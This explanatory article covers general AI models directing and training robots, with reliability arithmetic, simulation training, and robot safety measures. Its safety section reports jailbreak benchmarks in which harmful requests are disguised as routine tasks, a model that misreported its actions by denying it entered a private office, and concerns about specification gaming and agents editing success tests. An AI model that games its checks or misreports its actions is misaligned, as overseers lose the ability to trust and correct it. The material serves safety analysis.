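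Google reports a success rate of 96%. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, described large gains after a few weeks of post-training, which is further training for a particular kind of work. He also said that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, according to 智东西. This is encouraging because a factory has different lighting, more movement and less tidy bins than a laboratory.

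It also shows that the specialised model was not ready to use straight away. A few weeks is quick for a new factory job, but for a one-off task, a planner with ready-made commands would be much more convenient.

智东西 quotes an online commenter who argued that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. If Apollo handled one bracket a minute and the 96% applied to each bracket, it would get about 19 of 480 brackets wrong in an eight-hour shift. A container that needs ten brackets would have all ten right only about 66% of the time.

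Those figures would improve a lot if the robot could detect its mistakes. If it noticed every failed pick and had the same 96% chance on a second try, only 0.16% of brackets would still be wrong, or fewer than one per shift. A dropped bracket is fairly easy to notice, but one in the wrong container may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit it to a car.

凤凰网科技 notes that Google did not disclose the length of the task, the number of trials or the pace of the line. The precision of the 96% success rate depends heavily on the number of trials. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 80% if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but is probably at least 94% if it succeeded in 480 of 500.

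The pace matters because a robot that sorts brackets accurately but takes three times as long as a worker would hold up production unless several robots shared the job. It is also unclear whether people stepped in during the trial, and whether the 96% counts single brackets or full containers. A factory manager would learn most from a comparison with the workers who do the job now, or with a conventional bin-picking robot. The conventional robot may be faster at one kind of bracket, but a VLA could still be worth using if it can learn the next kind without new programming.

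### How Argon helped to train the new model

Besides replacing a specialised model or directing it, a general model can help train it, as Argon did with version 2.5. The specialised model then runs without the general one.

智东西 describes Argon as a simulation engine for this work. Argon built simulated copies of real scenes from images, then generated thousands of different practice attempts in them. Google combined this data with demonstrations on real robots to help version 2.5 adapt to new places and objects. The desk experiment used much the same method, and training in a simulation built from one photo improved a real robot's success rate.

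Argon also studied videos of robots at work, suggested why attempts had failed, and tested improvements in simulation and on real robots. Google hasn't published a worked example, but the toolbox lid task is a good basis for a hypothetical one.

Suppose the robot keeps failing to close the lid of a toolbox. Argon reviews the videos and suggests that the hand is pushing too close to the hinge. This is a reasonable guess, because closing the lid takes four times as much force at 5 centimetres from the hinge as at 20. Argon tries both distances on a simulated toolbox, and pushing farther from the hinge works. It generates a few thousand successful attempts with the toolbox in different positions, and researchers train the VLA on them alongside recordings from real robots. They then test the new version on a real toolbox, since the simulated hinge may have been looser than the real one.

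In cornhole, Argon could move the release point by a few centimetres, but a VLA has no setting for where to push a lid. It needs thousands of examples to learn the better movement. Once it has learned, the robot can close lids without sending requests to Argon.

Neither 智东西 nor 凤凰网科技 separates Argon's contribution from the other changes between versions. More real recordings may also have helped. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Apptronik opened its data-collection site in Austin that summer. The clearest way to measure Argon's effect would be to train version 2.5 twice, with and without the simulated attempts, and test both on the same real tasks.

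Contrary to a common argument, the rapid improvement of general models may not make specialised models unnecessary. If a better general model also builds better simulations and finds more of the specialised model's mistakes, both can improve together, and the gap between them at folding trousers may not close.

### Vedder's case for following language models

Vedder, who expects robot models to develop as language models did, argued in November 2026 that most specialised robotics research will become unnecessary. He bases this on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

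In Vedder's account, companies first trained language models to imitate enormous amounts of internet text. They then chose better text and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, with programs scoring the models' answers. Vedder writes that most of the computing power used in training now goes to this stage.

He gives two reasons why imitation was not enough. A model trained to imitate text learns to make confident guesses, because a guess usually looks more like the right answer than "I don't know". Imitation can also lead a model to confuse causes with things that merely occur alongside them. In a standard example, a driving model that can see the dashboard brake light may learn to brake only when the light is already on, because in recordings the light is on whenever the driver is braking. Reinforcement learning exposes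 this mistake, because the car never stops if the light has to come on first.

Reliability is a particular problem for robots because small errors add up over many decisions, and Parada says ER 2 can manage hundreds in one task.

Vedder places robotics between the first two stages of language models. Researchers know that scale and good data matter, but they have no equivalent of the internet to supply the data. Many companies therefore use a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". They let the robot try a task, have a person provide the right action when it goes wrong, and add these corrections to the training data. This works better than collecting only perfect demonstrations, which don't show the robot how to recover from mistakes such as dropping a cup. But somebody has to repeat the process for each new task, which Vedder considers untenable.

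He therefore wants to use reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes to make the imitated skills reliable. A million 30-second attempts would take one real robot almost a year, not counting the time to put everything back after each attempt. A simulator avoids that wait. It also records whether each attempt succeeded, which avoids many of the errors that video judges make.

Argon makes this plan more practical because it can build the scenes. Its work on version 2.5 is some evidence for Vedder's view, although 智东西 doesn't say that Google used reinforcement learning in those simulations. Google may have used the simulated attempts only as more examples to imitate.

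### Objections to Vedder's plan

The comparison with language models is weakest when the robot has to touch something. A language model practises programming on a real computer, so a program that passes its tests in training will usually pass the same tests later. A robot practises in a simulation that only approximates the world. If a simulated zip-lock bag closes under slightly less pressure than a real one, the robot will learn to press too lightly, even if it succeeds every time in the simulation.

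*The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026), a blog post from May, describes a similar progression to Vedder's, from large-scale training to reinforcement learning, but adds that a robot's intelligence must "survive contact with the physical" world. Researchers can partly address this by varying the simulation and correcting it with measurements from real robots. That takes specialised knowledge of motors, materials and friction, so it seems premature to say that only one research problem remains.

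Others put more weight on learning after the initial training. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, a talk given in May, before Vedder's post, Jin (2026) called for a move "from pretraining to experience-scaling embodied AI". The two views overlap, since Vedder also thinks that imitation alone will fail. Jin and Vedder differ more over how far pretraining can take a robot. Either way, a robot could get its later experience both in simulation and at work.

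Simulation is most convincing for objects that are rigid and easy to measure, such as a toolbox or a metal bracket. It seems less likely to replace real practice with trousers or rubbish bags soon. A sensible compromise would be to practise mostly in simulation and use real attempts to find where the simulation is wrong, which is roughly how Argon improved Apollo's throw.

Vedder's argument also doesn't imply that a chatbot will control robots. A company could follow his plan exactly and produce a dedicated robot model that can't write an email. To replace the specialised model, the general model would itself have to be trained on robot data and run fast enough to control a robot.

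### How OpenAI and NVIDIA divide the work

OpenAI appears to be moving towards using a general model in place of specialised ones. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model whose initial training included predicting both first-person human video and data from people steering robots by remote control. He credits this training with Astra's ability to control robots in basic tasks without being shown examples, and considers it a large advance on earlier models.

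Astra's results are consistent with that but don't prove it. It solved more tasks than Argon in the *Embodied First Exam* simulations but finished just behind Claude Opus 5.5 in RoboColiseum, so the robot data doesn't guarantee first place. A fair test would compare two versions of Astra that are identical except for this data. Contact is also still a weakness, since even Astra's successor could rarely put a dish in a rack in the November humanoid test.

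NVIDIA has built the division of labour into its robot models. GR00T N1, released in 2025 as the first GR00T model for humanoids, combines a vision-language model that runs about 10 times a second with an action network that produces movements at 120 steps a second. NVIDIA trained the two parts together. The action network receives the vision-language model's internal representation of the scene, so it doesn't depend on a written instruction for each step.

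Google's ER 2 and its VLA are separate models that communicate through tool calls. A developer can read the instructions they exchange and can replace either model without retraining the other. However, written instructions leave out detail. For example, "Pick up the mug by its handle" doesn't include the exact angle of the handle, so the VLA has to work that out again from the images. NVIDIA's design can pass on more of this detail, but it is harder to inspect when the robot does something strange.

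NVIDIA is also exploring general models as trainers. In its ENPIRE project, coding agents improved robot policies by running experiments, much as Argon did for version 2.5. Although NVIDIA and Google connect their planners and controllers differently, both have found a use for general models outside the robot's control loop.

### Which parts a general model could take over

The bracket job at Mercedes-Benz shows why a company might keep separate models even if Argon could do the work. Argon could probably sort some brackets with the same kind of commands it used on the mug. With three requests per bracket at four cents each, 480 brackets would cost about $58 a shift. If each answer took five seconds, Argon would also use 15 of the 60 seconds for each bracket to produce answers, leaving little time to recover from a failed grasp. A VLA avoids most of these delays, and one that runs on the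 robot keeps working when the factory's internet connection fails.

Cheaper and faster general models would weaken this argument, but they would still need robot data to learn skills such as how hard to squeeze a plastic bag. OpenAI's approach could eventually combine speed and these physical skills in one model. Even then, a company might run a small version of it on the robot and the full version elsewhere, which would in practice resemble today's planner and VLA.

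A general model could replace the planner more easily than the VLAs. General models are already good at planning work such as interpreting a scene, choosing the next step and checking the result. ER 2's main advantage over Argon is speed, and general models tend to get faster and cheaper with each generation. Google could plausibly stop making a separate planner within a few years while continuing to train VLAs. It would have much less reason to keep the VLAs if a general model could fold trousers, seal a zip-lock bag and tie a rubbish bag as reliably and quickly as they do on the same robot.

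## What keeps a robot directed by such a model from doing harm?

A robot directed by a general model can do harm in three main ways. The model may carry out a harmful instruction, misjudge a scene and cause an accident, or train a skill that goes wrong outside the conditions it was practised in. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop the robot from slipping on a slippery floor, so the robot also needs limits that hold whatever the model does. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident.

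### Harmful instructions

In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether AI models would refuse to do dangerous things with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three models were given five hazardous tasks across 300 trials and explicitly refused only 22 times. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

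Twenty of the refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model tried each task 20 times, which would mean that this model refused the task every time and that the models refused almost nothing else. One of the three models, MolmoAct2, is a specialised robot model. If it outputs only movements, as most VLAs do, it could not refuse in words.

Refusals were rare, at 22 of 300 trials (7%), but that count is hard to reconcile with the 97% in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026). The 97% may cover only some of the trials, or an arm may have started moving before the model refused.

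Argon was not one of the three models. Google's evidence that Argon resists harmful instructions comes from its own tests.

### ASIMOV-Jailbreak

Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark, on 10 November 2026. It tests whether a model resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A request might present a dangerous action as part of a cleaning job. 智东西 reports that the benchmark has hundreds of prompts covering dozens of scenarios, and that Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

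智东西 presents those percentages as ASIMOV-Jailbreak scores, but EconoTimes writes that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on that benchmark. 智东西's account seems more likely, since Google published the benchmark and the percentages on the same day and both concern jailbreaks.

If the benchmark had 400 prompts, Argon would have failed on 2 and ER 2 on 72, a difference too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the underlying models, because ER 2 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from an earlier generation. With 2 failures in 400, Argon's true failure rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 2%.

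A user can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 139 attempts would give the user an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

Neither report explains how Google scored the answers. This matters because a model can write a refusal and still send the robot a command, or refuse only after completing the first dangerous step. The score would also be easier to interpret alongside Argon's results on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would resist 100% of attacks but be useless in a kitchen, where many ordinary jobs involve knives and heat.

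The misuse assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people, but no section on robots. The report's section on jailbreak resistance covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. The report also describes monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. These measures could catch someone who repeatedly sends a robot dangerous requests through the API, but probably not before the first request reaches the robot.

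### Misjudged scenes

A model inclined to act safely can still cause an accident. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models almost always gave safe written answers. When they controlled the robot, they often misinterpreted their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

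The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the gap between writing and acting, which may well exist in Argon too, is a good reason not to rely on written tests alone.

The earlier ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test for this kind of mistake. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the first one. "Semantic safety" means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and how people use them. A collision sensor can detect that a robot's hand is about to touch a pan, but not that the pan is full of hot oil. The researchers used hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes to generate questions about undesirable situations. They also had a model write "constitutions", lists of rules for a robot's behaviour, and revise them to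 handle exceptions. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced ASIMOV-2.0 later in 2025. It turns accounts of real injuries, and operating limits such as the most a robot may lift, into realistic images and videos. The videos show a safe situation becoming dangerous, so a model has to identify both the risk and the last moment to step in. Google DeepMind shows an earlier Gemini Robotics model doing this with a video of a child near an electrical socket, where even an accurate answer may be useless if it comes a second late.

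Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with the July 2026 robot models. Parada says it tests whether a model refuses to call a tool when that would be unsafe, judges whether a job is feasible, and asks a person for help when unsure. This test is closer to how Argon directs a robot, because Argon also works by calling commands.

### Steering around hazards

Google added a safeguard to Gemini Robotics 2.5 that 智东西 calls inference-time guidance. While the robot carries out a task, the system adjusts its actions to avoid nearby physical hazards, without retraining for each new obstacle.

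Google's exact method isn't public, but a common version works with policies that start from a rough plan and refine it in several steps. At each step, the program also calculates a penalty that grows as the planned path gets closer to a hazard, and pushes the path in the direction that reduces the penalty:

new plan = refined plan − λ × ∇C(refined plan)

Here C is the penalty, ∇C is the direction in which it rises fastest, and λ controls the strength of the push. Suppose the hand should stay 10 centimetres from a person's arm, but the first plan passes within 4. If each push removes half of the shortfall, the distance becomes 7 centimetres, then 8.5, then 9.25. The policy may also be pulling the path back towards the object the robot has to grasp, so the final path is a compromise. The correction also depends on the cameras detecting the arm.

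智东西 reports that guidance raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. The article doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, though it describes the model's general improvements as relative. If the rate near people started at 50%, a relative gain of 43% would bring it to about 72%, and a gain of 43 points to 93%.

Even so, the figures limit how high the earlier success rates could have been, since no rate can exceed 100%. If the gains are relative, the robot previously completed at most 75% of tasks safely near obstacles and 70% near people. If they are percentage points, the maximums are 67% and 57%. So without guidance, at least three in ten attempts near people failed or involved an unsafe movement. Some of those attempts may have been harmless, such as when the robot stopped before finishing.

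### Limits that don't depend on the model

Industrial robots have long relied on simpler protections. The motor controller can cap speed and force, a stop button can halt the machine, and a fence or scanner can keep people at a distance. These work even if the AI model is wrong.

Force limits suit slow work. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, allows a brief blow to the chest of up to 280 newtons. It estimates the highest safe contact speed as

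v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the chest (25,000 newtons per metre), and μ combines the masses of the robot part and the body, with 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a body mass of 40, this gives about 0.9 metres per second. A hand throwing a cornhole bag over regulation distance moves ten times as fast. No reasonable force limit would make that swing safe to stand next to, so people have to stay out of the arm's reach and the bag's path.

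The distance people need to keep depends on how quickly the robot can stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly a metre if a scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. If an AI model takes one second to notice the person instead, the distance grows to 2.4 metres. Hansen and Xu show ER 2 halting a humanoid when someone comes near and resuming once the area is clear. This is a useful extra layer, but Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature in an earlier model was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

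A "safety-rated" robot stop function must meet a limit on dangerous failures. A common level, PL d, allows less than one per million hours of operation. Engineers reach it with duplicate circuits and parts whose failure rates they know. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for a large AI model operating in an unfamiliar room. Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 accordingly bars users from safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury.

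Cutting the power stops most factory arms safely, because brakes hold their joints, but a humanoid on legs would fall over. If a robot as tall as the first Apollo toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A legged robot therefore needs a controlled stop in which it steps or kneels into a stable position, and its balance software must keep working throughout.

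Existing standards don't deal with this well. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, got a major revision in 2025, but it mostly concerns machines that stay upright without power. That year engineers were still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance actively. ISO standards often take about three years to develop, so humanoid makers in 2026 have had to rely largely on rules written for other machines. This helps explain why Apptronik designed the wheeled Apollo 2, but not the legged one, around existing standards.

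### When the model writes the training code

A skill that a model has taught itself adds a different kind of risk, because the robot can do harm without anyone giving a harmful instruction. Suppose Argon trains a throw in a simulation that contains only a robot, a board and a bag. The throw works well, but when a child walks in front of the real board, Apollo still throws, because the policy was never trained to wait for people. Argon might recognise the danger in a photo, but it isn't involved during the swing.

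Some faults of this kind are visible in the code. Suppose the program awards one point for a bag in the hole and subtracts one for a fall. A cautious throw that goes in 80% of the time and never topples the robot averages 0.80 points. A violent throw that goes in 95% of the time and topples the robot the other 5% averages 0.90, so training favours the violent throw. Subtracting ten points for a fall would reverse the result. An engineer who read the code could notice this problem in a minute.

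Google hasn't said who, if anyone, reviewed Argon's cornhole code before Apollo moved. A short throwing routine is easy to review, but agents can write code much faster than people can read it. The agents in NVIDIA's ENPIRE project tried a new idea about every two minutes. It is more practical for people to review the parts that stay fixed, such as the speed limits and the test for success, and to keep the agent from editing them. The ENPIRE researchers kept their agents from editing the success test.

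A second AI model can review the rest, though it may miss the same problems as the first. Google's safety report on Argon assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", and a model that games a programming test could also game a robot's score. The robot should also keep its own records, because the model may misreport what it did. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

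Engineers can check a good deal before the first real movement:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Wrong units, missing limits, a badly chosen penalty | Faults inside a trained neural network |
| Comparing the planned movement with the robot's limits | Excessive speed or force, an arm that hits the torso | Errors in the data about the robot |
| Thousands of simulated trials with varied conditions | Rare falls, trouble with a heavier bag | Anything missing from the simulation, such as people |
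| Repeating the trials in a separately written simulator | Physics mistakes in the first simulator | Wrong measurements used in both |

If a robot never falls in 3,000 varied simulated throws, its chance of falling is probably below 0.1% per throw under those conditions, but the real floor may be more slippery than any in the simulation.

The first attempts on the real robot should take place in an empty area, with the robot on a safety hoist and no bag in its hand. Engineers often begin at reduced speed, which is sensible, but a robot that stays steady at half speed can still fall at full speed. The forces that a swinging arm puts on the rest of the body grow with the square of its speed, so a half-speed swing produces only about a quarter of the full-speed forces. The hoist should stay on until the robot has made many full-speed throws.
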